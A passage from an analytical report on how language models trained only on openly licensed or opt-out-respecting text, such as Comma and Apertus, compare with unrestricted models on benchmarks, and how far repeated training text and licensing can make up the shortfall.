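To compare the collections, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. They also included three corpora compiled without regard to licences: the Pile, a mixed collection from 2020; OSCAR, web text with little filtering; and FineWeb, web text with heavy filtering.

The benchmarks fall roughly into two groups. ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects. The others are about everyday life. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description, often of an ordinary activity. In PIQA, it picks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work, and in CommonsenseQA, it answers questions about things most people know.

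| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile, cleaned and weighted | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
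| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

(The last column averages the seven scores that the researchers list for each corpus, two of which the table leaves out. Their own printed averages are one to two points higher and don't match those scores.)

The Common Pile easily beats the other open collections, though the comparison somewhat favored it. The researchers used these same benchmarks to help choose their source weights, but used the rival corpora as published. Common Corpus also includes text in many languages, which doesn't help on an English test. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, a separate comparison of training corpora by LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets, includes Common Corpus as an example of a raw multilingual pool.

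The model trained on the Common Pile scores level with the

one trained on OSCAR, slightly above the one trained on the Pile and 3.2 points below the one trained on FineWeb, all three of which are unrestricted datasets. HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA account for 90% of the gap with FineWeb. The Common Pile and FineWeb models tie on ARC, and the Common Pile model leads by 0.4 points on MMLU. That lead means very little because both models score only a few points above guessing on MMLU, but there is no sign of a loss in academic subjects.

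One explanation for the loss is subject matter. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. Scientists and programmers routinely give their work an open licence, but people who post about fixing a bicycle mostly don't. The other explanation, which Kandpal and colleagues favour in their announcement, is that FineWeb's developers started with a far larger pool of text and could discard more of it.

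OSCAR helps to separate the two explanations, because it has the everyday subjects of the web without the strict selection. On PIQA, it scores about halfway between the Common Pile and FineWeb, which suggests that both are partly right. On HellaSwag, it is barely ahead of the Common Pile, so selection seems to matter more there. The corpora also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough guide. The distinction matters in practice because a larger supply of open text would allow stricter selection, but it would not add the missing subjects until the people who write about them choose open licences.

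The Common Pile also includes a small set of question-and-answer exercises, which might have given its model an unfair advantage. The researchers left Winogrande out of the comparison because its questions were in that set. When they retrained the model without the exercises, its average fell from 39.2 to 38.5, with the largest drops on HellaSwag (2.3 points) and PIQA (2.0).

### Comma against models of its own size

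Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 28 billion tokens is tiny. They trained Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens of the weighted mixture, and Comma v0.1-2T on two passes through the same mixture. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, was also trained only on open text. The researchers compared both models with others of the same size and token count whose training data was unrestricted.

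| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval (code) | Average of 11 | Average without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1 trillion tokens* | | | | | | |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| *2 trillion tokens* | | | | | | |
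| Comma v0.1-2T | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |

On the overall average, Comma beats Llama 1 and Llama 2 and loses to DeepSeek LLM by 1.4 points. So at this size and with the same training budget, a model limited to openly licensed text performs about as well on average as these three.

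That result depends a lot on the coding tests included in the average. Two of the eleven benchmarks test code, and Comma v0.1-1T scores nearly twice as high as Llama 1 on one of them. This makes sense, since code is the kind of text people most often release under open licences. Without the two coding benchmarks, Comma falls about a point behind Llama 1 and a point and a half behind Llama 2.

The larger models are still weak in everyday knowledge. Comma trails Llama 1 by 13.6 points on HellaSwag and Llama 2 by 11.8. It compares better on CommonsenseQA, where Comma v0.1-2T scores 64.0, slightly above Llama 2 but below DeepSeek LLM's 66.6.

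Some scores on individual tests are unreliable. When the researchers repeated the trillion-token run with small changes to the training recipe, the overall average stayed between 53.5 and 53.8, but scores on the harder half of ARC ranged from 45.2 to 50.8. Comma v0.1-1T scored 52.8 on that test against Llama 1's 44.5, and part of that lead may be due to luck.

The choice of opponents also flatters Comma. The unrestricted models date from 2023 and 2024, before developers had learned to filter web text as well as FineWeb's did. In the small test, open text kept up with the older corpora and lost to FineWeb, and the same thing could well happen at 7 billion parameters. The study has no 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of FineWeb, so it can't settle the matter. (It does list Qwen3 8B, which scores far higher than Comma but read 36 trillion tokens.)

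In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer and smaller model, TinyComma 1.8B. To stop large models from reproducing copyrighted books, their method limits how far a large model's predictions can differ from those of a small model trained only on open text. They needed a small model whose tokens matched Llama 3.1's, so they trained one on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile, using a single machine with eight chips. It did better on standard benchmarks than models of similar size trained on the other open collections. They credit the quality of the Common Pile, and they hadn't tried very hard to tune the model.

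The study also tested whether the models stated facts accurately in their own writing, which multiple-choice benchmarks don't measure. When the models wrote short biographies, web searches supported only 9% of the factual claims from TinyComma and 16% of those from the version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens. These poor results don't show that open text caused the errors, because the unrestricted models in the study were many times larger. A small model trained on unlicensed text might invent just as much.

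### Public-domain text alone

A developer could avoid licences by using only public-domain text, which nobody owns. Going by the sizes that Kandpal and colleagues list, public-domain sources make up about half of the cleaned Common Pile. But they supply only about a tenth of the tokens that Comma trained on, because most of that half is patents, which the researchers did not rate highly as training text.

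KL3M is the closest to a test of public-domain text alone, since nearly all of it is government documents. The model trained on it was the weakest of the seven, with an MMLU score barely above guessing. But court filings and regulations are a narrow range of text, and a public-domain corpus with more books might do better.

The Common Pile includes almost 300,000 books from the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive, many of them scanned with outdated software. Kandpal and colleagues are confident that modern software would improve the text dramatically. For now, cleaning removes more than 40% of the book text by size, and the training mixture uses only a quarter of what remains from two of the four book collections. The books probably have problems besides bad scans, because even the Project Gutenberg books, which volunteers proofread, got a single training pass, while most of the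 smaller sources got six. Old books can also contain passages that are offensive by modern standards, and Langlais and colleagues trained a separate model to find them.

One of the extra Comma runs gave a less discouraging result. Kandpal and colleagues split a trillion tokens of training into three equal stages. In the first, about 96% of the text was in the public domain, mainly patents (67%) and books from before 1929 (19%). The second stage used the normal mixture, and the third used the best sources. The finished model averaged 53.5, against 53.8 for one trained on the normal mixture throughout, a difference within the noise. It seems that a model can learn much of what it needs from dull or dated text if it is trained on better text afterwards. One run can't establish that, and it doesn't show how the model would have done without the better text.

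The models trained on Common Corpus, most of which is in the public domain, seem weaker at everyday reasoning than at grammar. The smaller one, with 350 million parameters, scored 77.4% on a test of grammar in many languages, slightly above the 76.2% of Google's Gemma 3 270M. On two tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing earns 50%, it scored 50.9% and 53.3%. Langlais and colleagues describe their models as comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar, but Gemma 3 1B beat their 1.2-billion-parameter model by five to seven points on the reasoning tests. The training budgets weren't equal, so the text may not be the only cause of the shortfall, but Comma shows the same weakness on HellaSwag and PIQA.

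Historical text lacks information about later events, and cleaning it can't fix that. Common Corpus records the year of its old books and newspapers, so that researchers can train models on writing from before a chosen date. In the United States, the copyright on books from before 1929 had expired by 2024, and another year's books follow every January. A model trained only on those books could write fluent English but would have no information about the Second World War or computers. Patents and government documents can cover some later events, but they contain little about ordinary life.

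### Whether the supply is growing

Open text is accumulating fairly quickly. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the text in the Common Pile has been created since 2020. But openly licensed text isn't always easy to get. Stack Exchange stopped posting copies of its sites to the Internet Archive in July 2024, and the export tool it now offers leaves out many questions that are still on the sites. Kandpal's team therefore worked mainly from copies that users had uploaded in December 2024, and took missing questions and answers from the last official copies.

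The Common Pile hasn't had a second edition. The project shares its models on a page called *Comma v0.1 Artifacts* (2025), which lists only the two original Comma models and their training data. Common Corpus has more tokens, about two trillion, because it covers many languages. Langlais and colleagues say this is enough on its own only for small models.

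## How far a limited supply of text can be stretched

A corpus can be large enough for a small model but too small for a larger or longer training run. Comma performed about as well as older models of its size when all of them had trained on one or two trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B is slightly larger than Comma, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion. The cleaned Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, so a developer would have to train on the same text almost eighty times to match that run. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their best sources about twelve times in the longer of Comma's two runs. A developer who needs more text can repeat what they have more times, buy more, or look for training methods that need less.

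### How much text a model needs

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier finding about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a similar amount of computation because its developers trained it on four times as much text. The resulting rule is to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a trillion tokens is enough for a model with 50 billion parameters, while a model with 530 billion needs about 11 trillion.

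The rule gives the cheapest way to train a model to a given standard, but developers often use far more text than it recommends. Qwen3 8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. A small model costs less to run, so if enough people use it, the savings can cover the cost of the extra training. A requirement to get permission for training data can therefore leave even the developer of a small model short of text.

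### What repeated text is worth

Researchers usually judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

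Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text, and recorded the loss of each. They wanted to know how much fresh text would have given the same loss as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass is worth a little less than the one before, by a constant fraction $\delta$. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth

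$$D' = U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^R U$$

fresh tokens. When $\delta$ is small, this is close to

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right), \qquad R^* = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

The best fit to their results was $R^* \approx 15.4$, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. The table applies the formula to a corpus of one trillion tokens. The last column is the part of the loss that more text would remove, calculated as $1488/D'^{\,0.35}$ from the same paper's fitted values (the calculation used the unrounded exponent).

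| Training text | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 1 | 1 | 0.087 |
| 4 passes | 4 | 3.7 | 0.055 |
| 16 passes | 16 | 10.6 | 0.038 |
| 36 passes | 36 | 14.8 | 0.034 |
| Unlimited passes | no limit | 16.4 | 0.033 |
| 36 trillion fresh tokens, 1 pass | 36 | 36 | 0.025 |

Training a model on the same text four times is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. The sixteenth pass still helps about 39% as much as a pass over new text would, but after that the returns fall quickly, and no amount of repetition makes a trillion tokens worth more than 16.4 trillion tokens of unrepeated text.

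The last column is more encouraging for a restricted developer than the third because fresh text has diminishing returns too. Sixteen passes supply less than a third of the 36 trillion tokens but nearly four fifths of the reduction in loss. A small difference in loss can still matter for a model's abilities, and the formula doesn't predict that effect.

By this formula, a developer would need about 9.7 trillion unique tokens to match 36 trillion fresh tokens with four passes, or 3.4 trillion with sixteen. Common Corpus, with about two trillion tokens, could not match more than about 33 trillion fresh tokens, no matter how often it was repeated. The limit for the cleaned Common Pile is about 7.5 trillion.

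A shortage of text also makes extra parameters less useful. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a similar formula to model size and found that surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens do. By their fit, the best model size for a single pass over a trillion unique tokens is about 51 billion parameters. A larger model, whatever its size, would count under the formula as having at most about 320 billion parameters.

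### How far to trust the formula

There is good evidence that a model can train on the same text a few times with little harm to its performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, Muennighoff and colleagues found no significant difference between training on repeated text and training on new text, up to about four passes.

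The figures for many passes are much less certain. The researchers fitted the formula to 182 training runs of models that had between 7 million and 9 billion parameters and used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. None of the runs processed more than 900 billion tokens, so every row of the table above is an extrapolation. The formula explained about 78% of the variation in loss among the runs. It also assumes that extra passes never harm a model, and the researchers left out some runs in which extra passes did. In one set of experiments, models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through.

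The formula also describes repeating a whole corpus, whereas Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources much more than others. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly degraded a model. Comma's repetition was far milder, but its developers couldn't use this formula to estimate how much it hurt the model.

A developer can also stretch a corpus by adding code or by filtering less strictly. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with Python code and saw no loss on language tasks. They suggest doubling a corpus with code and then training on it four times, which they expect to work as well as having eight times as much text. This suits openly licensed data, since code is one of the few things it contains in bulk, although code won't teach a model much medicine or history. Filtering less strictly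 doesn't always help. In their main tests, removing near-duplicates didn't improve scores, but keeping only the text that another model predicted most easily did.

### Newer ways to learn from the same text

Later researchers have found training settings that work better when text is repeated. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these studies. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied how best to train a model when the amount of text is fixed and computing power is unlimited. They found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. (Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, which discourages the model from memorising its training text.) Training several models independently and averaging their predictions helped further. Other teams got improvements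 by adjusting weight decay to the number of passes through the text, or by averaging the predictions of copies of a model saved at different points in a training run.

Satheesh and colleagues then tried a recipe for repeated data outside language. With one training run, they matched models that had up to 56 times as much distinct data on molecules, and 24 times as much on DNA and on crystal structures. The models they matched were trained with an established recipe in each field. But the datasets are small (the crystal model used only 10 million distinct tokens), and the results don't show that the recipe would save as much data when training on trillions of tokens of English.

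If it did, the 16.4 trillion ceiling would be too low, because $R^*$ depends on how the developer trains the model. Training would take more computation, since an extra pass over old text requires as much as a first pass over the same amount of new text, and averaging five models means training all five. A permission rule would then raise developers' costs more than it would limit their models' capabilities, and the added cost would affect a university sooner than OpenAI.

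### How much more text there is

Even developers who ignore permission will eventually run short of text. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that models will nearly exhaust good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. These dates depend heavily on how good text must be to count and how fast developers use it up, so I wouldn't rely on any one of them.

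Developers with no restrictions also have to repeat text once they run out of new text. After that, a permission rule no longer widens the gap in text supply between them and restricted developers.

Paid licences can add to the permitted supply, but individual deals add few tokens. Licensing the ten news sites that Fan and colleagues restored would enlarge the cleaned Common Pile by about 0.2%, and licensing the nine medical sites would enlarge it by about 2%. Together, all 1,158 news publishers in that study held roughly 180 billion tokens, which would be a big addition to the Common Pile but is only 0.5% of what Qwen3 trained on. Publishers' full archives may hold more than the web pages in that corpus.

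Buying text in bulk would be expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying people for writing a pretraining corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. That is several times the hundreds of millions that developing a leading system costs, according to Bengio and colleagues. Licences therefore make more sense for specialist knowledge than for volume. The medical sites, for example, improved medical scores despite their small size.

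Developers can also pay for data made to order. 姚 describes Snorkel AI, which sells training sets designed by experts. The company recently reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion after its revenue grew eighteenfold in a year. For a cancer centre in New York, specialists wrote eight rules for sorting patient records and checked the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model classified a marker used in breast cancer treatment with 93% accuracy. Such data can teach a model a particular task, but nobody is going to commission trillions of tokens of it.

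### Whether models now need less text

Leading models have recently become much better at predicting text. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In a study for the evaluator METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's figures, which also fell faster in 2026.

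A lower loss could come from more text, more computation or a larger share of code in the training mix, as well as from models learning more from each token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code as a possible source of gains, and wanted to see OpenAI's results plotted against the computation used. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then scaled up. The measurement may also be imperfect. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small and that the change of tokenizer from GPT-4 to GPT-4o may have affected the scores.

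Anthropic's disclosures about computation are more specific. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. This says very little about text. Training takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

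operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters in use for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. With $10^{26}$ operations, a developer could train a model of 100 billion parameters on 167 trillion tokens, far more than Qwen3 had. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 60 tokens for each. That would be 27 trillion tokens, and the run would still fit under the limit. The numbers are speculative, but they show that a model can be cheap to compute and still need more text than any open collection holds.

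Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese base model, with about 50 times less computation. This figure also doesn't show how much less text Magic used. Magic used about seven times less if the saving came equally from parameters and tokens, but just as much if it came entirely from a smaller model.

Some gains in ability don't show up in pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o (0.902 against 0.904) but scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Most of the difference in scores came from post-training.

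Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contribution of text from that of training methods. They trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public corpora, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer corpora cut the computation needed to reach the same scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, ten million times fewer than Anthropic's figure, so the split may be different for leading models.

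A developer restricted to open text can use all of the better training recipes but only some of the methods that made the corpora better. Improved extraction and filtering methods work as well on licensed pages as on any others. But a rule requiring permission forbids broader scraping of the web, and strict filtering needs a large pool of text to select from, such as the one used to build FineWeb.

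## Permitted-data models compared with the leading models

Measuring the best-effort gap for a rule starts with finding the best model built under it. The models with the fullest published results are Comma, for open licences, and the Swiss model Apertus, for opt-outs, which was trained on web text whose owners haven't opted out. Both are well behind the leading models, but mostly for different reasons.

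### Comma against Qwen3

Kandpal and colleagues list Qwen3 8B's scores beside Comma's only as a point of reference, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run used. Qwen3 is also slightly larger, so its training took about 20 times as much computation. DeepSeek LLM had the same training budget as Comma but no restriction on its data, so it helps to show how much of the gap between Comma and Qwen3 comes from the restriction and how much from Qwen3's larger budget.

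| Benchmark | Comma v0.1-2T | DeepSeek LLM | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3's lead over Comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 44.2 | 43.1 | 94.5 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 49.8 | 48.5 | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 41.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 | 26.0 |
| HellaSwag | 64.4 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 12.6 |
| ARC, harder half | 45.8 | 49.5 | 57.2 | 11.4 |
| BoolQ | 78.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 5.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.2 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 4.6 |
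| ARC, easier half | 71.8 | 67.7 | 74.5 | 2.7 |
| SocialIQA | 52.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 2.4 |
| Average | 57.4 | 58.8 | 71.3 | 13.9 |

The two coding tests and MMLU account for two thirds of Qwen3's lead. DeepSeek LLM does about as badly as Comma on all three, so training Comma on the same amount of unrestricted text would probably have changed little. On both HellaSwag and PIQA, however, DeepSeek LLM comes within three points of Qwen3 with an eighteenth of the training tokens, while Comma scores well below. These two tests cover everyday knowledge, which openly licensed text lacks and a bigger training budget wouldn't supply.

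On average, DeepSeek LLM scores 1.4 points higher than Comma, and Qwen3 scores 12.5 points higher than DeepSeek LLM. The 1.4-point gap understates the effect of open licences, because they also limit how many tokens a developer can find. Kandpal and colleagues had already used some sources up to 16 times, and they think a mixture planned for two trillion tokens would have done better.

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text gives a rough estimate of how much of the token shortage is due to licences. By that formula, limited text adds about 0.070 to Comma's loss and 0.025 to Qwen3's. Repeating the cleaned Common Pile endlessly would lower Comma's figure to about 0.043. A developer with unlimited computing power could therefore remove three fifths of the difference between the two models' figures, but the other two fifths would remain because there is too little permitted text.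 These figures are extrapolations, so the true shares may be quite different.

### The rule behind Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in September 2025 with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. It has 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as in Comma's longer run. About 40% of the text is in languages other than English.

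Apertus is "fully open", meaning its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are "open-weight" models. Anyone can download them, but the companies haven't released the training data.

For pretraining, the team filtered public web collections retroactively, using robots.txt files from January 2025. It also removed personal information and toxic text. Post-training data mostly comes as ready-made sets of questions and answers, so the team could check licences and drop sets with restrictive ones.

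This rule is much weaker than "openly licensed", because it admits copyrighted pages whose owners have said nothing. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the second version of the model in *Apertus 1.5*. For one large collection of web pages with images, they treated silence as consent and removed only the sites known to refuse, which discarded about 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were on record would have discarded about 96%. They couldn't apply opt-outs at all to some other image collections, which record only where a picture is hosted.

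The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text. *Apertus* describes a variant of the "Goldfish" objective, which leaves a random selection of tokens out of the scoring during training. The model still receives those tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them, so it is never trained to reproduce a whole passage. The method suppressed word-for-word recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training, with no reported loss on benchmarks. This may matter more to a newspaper than the opt-out filter does, because copies of its articles remain on other sites.

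### What the small model can do

Xu and colleagues tested both versions of Apertus and several competing models with the same software. The table gives their average scores for base models, before post-training.

| Base model | General language | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 66.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 66.6 | 43.5 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
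| OLMo 3 7B | 61.9 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 42.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.6 | 60.1 | 71.9 | 48.3 |

Meta says Llama 3.1 was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Fan and colleagues used. Comparing it with Apertus 1.0 8B is therefore close to a test of how opt-outs affect models trained on the same number of tokens, although the two training recipes differ in many other ways. Apertus scores slightly lower in general language and slightly higher in factual knowledge and in other languages. Its only large deficit is 11.5 points in reasoning, maths and code.

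Apertus 1.5 obeys the same opt-out rule but beats Llama 3.1 by 7.6 points in the same group. Its developers continued training the first version on four trillion more tokens, with extra maths and code, which make up 15% of the text in the main stages of the new training and 41% in the last stage. Plenty of maths and code was evidently available under the rule, so the earlier deficit arose because the first version hadn't learned enough from it, rather than because text was missing.

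Qwen3.5 9B is far ahead of Apertus in knowledge and reasoning. It is also far ahead of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 (a fully open model from the American non-profit Ai2), so its lead over Apertus is weak evidence about the effect of opt-outs.

### Apertus 1.5

The new version came out on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It accepts images and audio, handles inputs of up to 262,144 tokens (four times the previous limit), and has an optional "thinking" mode that works through a problem before answering. Xu and colleagues also rebuilt its post-training to make it better at following instructions and using tools.

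The 70-billion-parameter model had more problems in training than the small one. Xu and colleagues had planned to train it on about four trillion more tokens, but halved that to free computing time for the next Apertus. Only 1.1 trillion of those two trillion tokens were plain text. They also found that the original 70B model had probably been trained with too low a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

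The results below compare the finished 70B model with others, all with thinking switched off. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA contains difficult four-option science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Global-MMLU contains MMLU questions in many languages.

| Benchmark | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
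|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.8 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 69.6 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.7 |

(K2-V2, from a group called the K2 Team, is also fully open. Its IFEval score is strange for a model so good at maths and may come from a formatting problem in the test.)

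The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with top open models of equal size on the project's home page, *Open weights, open data, open science*. Whether this is true of the small model depends on which model it is compared with. After post-training, it beats Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of the 19 benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' main comparison but loses to Qwen3.5 9B on 15. The claim is hard to defend for the large model, which loses to Llama 3.3 70B, an older model of the same size, on 17 of the 19.

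Instruction following is the exception. Apertus 1.5 8B scores 87.1 on IFEval, up from 68.4 for the first version and above Qwen3.5 9B's 84.3. It also leads on two similar tests.

Languages are another relative strength. The small model trails Qwen3.5 by 13 points in English knowledge, but by an average of about six across the twelve scores Xu and colleagues list for multilingual and cultural tests. On Global-MMLU, the deficit is 15 points. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the strength a little when they write that the deficit shrinks to two or three points on these tests.

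### What users found

Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, asked companies that had tried Apertus how it was doing a year after launch. Artificialy, a Swiss AI firm, often prefers it for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages, and the canton of Ticino is switching to it for translating official documents. But Artificialy finds it weaker than other open-weight models at agentic work, in which a model carries out several steps by itself. Ibrahim also reports that the large Apertus model is well behind similarly sized rivals in programming, maths and reasoning, consistent with the Apertus team's own benchmarks.

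The digital agency Liip compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Both systems answered the same 20 questions, and automatic scoring rated each answer from 1 to 6. Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna averaged 5.15. Luna won six questions, Apertus won two, and they tied on twelve.

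Apertus did worse at keeping to the city's documents, with a faithfulness score of 0.61 against Luna's 0.80. But the test wasn't equal, because Liip gave Luna twice as much source text per question, as Apertus costs about four times as much per token, and the two systems used different software to find the text. Apertus 1.5 couldn't name Zurich's mayor, probably because the search software hadn't found the right page. Twenty questions about one city are far too few to rank two models.

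### How far away the frontier is

Google's Gemma 4 31B leads Apertus 1.5 70B by 28.4 points on MMLU-Pro, 40.0 on GPQA and 25.8 on MATH, with fewer than half as many parameters. The leading closed models are stronger than Gemma, so these leads are a lower limit on the best-effort gap for opt-outs. Apertus's thinking mode doesn't help on GPQA, where the 70B model scores 30.1 with it, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

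Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at Artificialy, told Ibrahim that Apertus 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched. This is one person's estimate and covers only the first version, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

Comma trails the leading models by more than Apertus does, although the two were tested under different conditions, so their scores can't be directly subtracted. Comma was trained on far fewer tokens than Apertus and has had no post-training. The other models trained on open collections, such as TinyComma and those built on Common Corpus, are smaller than Comma.

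This comparison assumes that Apertus is the best model that honours opt-outs. If the developer of a leading model also deletes, without saying so, its old copies of pages that have since opted out, the true gap between the best such model and the leading models is small or even zero. The gap for open licences is much less doubtful, since the big web-trained models plainly use text that lacks such licences.

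Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus team, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the team aims to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models.

### Where the gap comes from

K2-V2 is the most useful comparison for separating the causes, because it has the same number of parameters as the large Apertus and its team isn't known to have applied opt-outs to old pages. The two base models perform similarly. On MMLU-Pro, K2-V2 scores 45.4 and Apertus 1.5 scores 43.8. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Apertus is slightly ahead, by 70.7 to 68.6. The big differences appear after post-training, which makes it possible to roughly divide the 28.4-point gap with Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro by cause.

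| Part of the MMLU-Pro gap | Points |
|---|---|
| K2-V2's lead over Apertus before post-training | 1.6 |
| Growth of that lead during post-training | 15.3 |
| Gemma 4's lead over K2-V2 | 11.5 |

These figures are approximate because the base and finished models were tested under different conditions. But they suggest that most of the gap between two fully open models of this size arose after pretraining, the stage that uses nearly all the disputed text.

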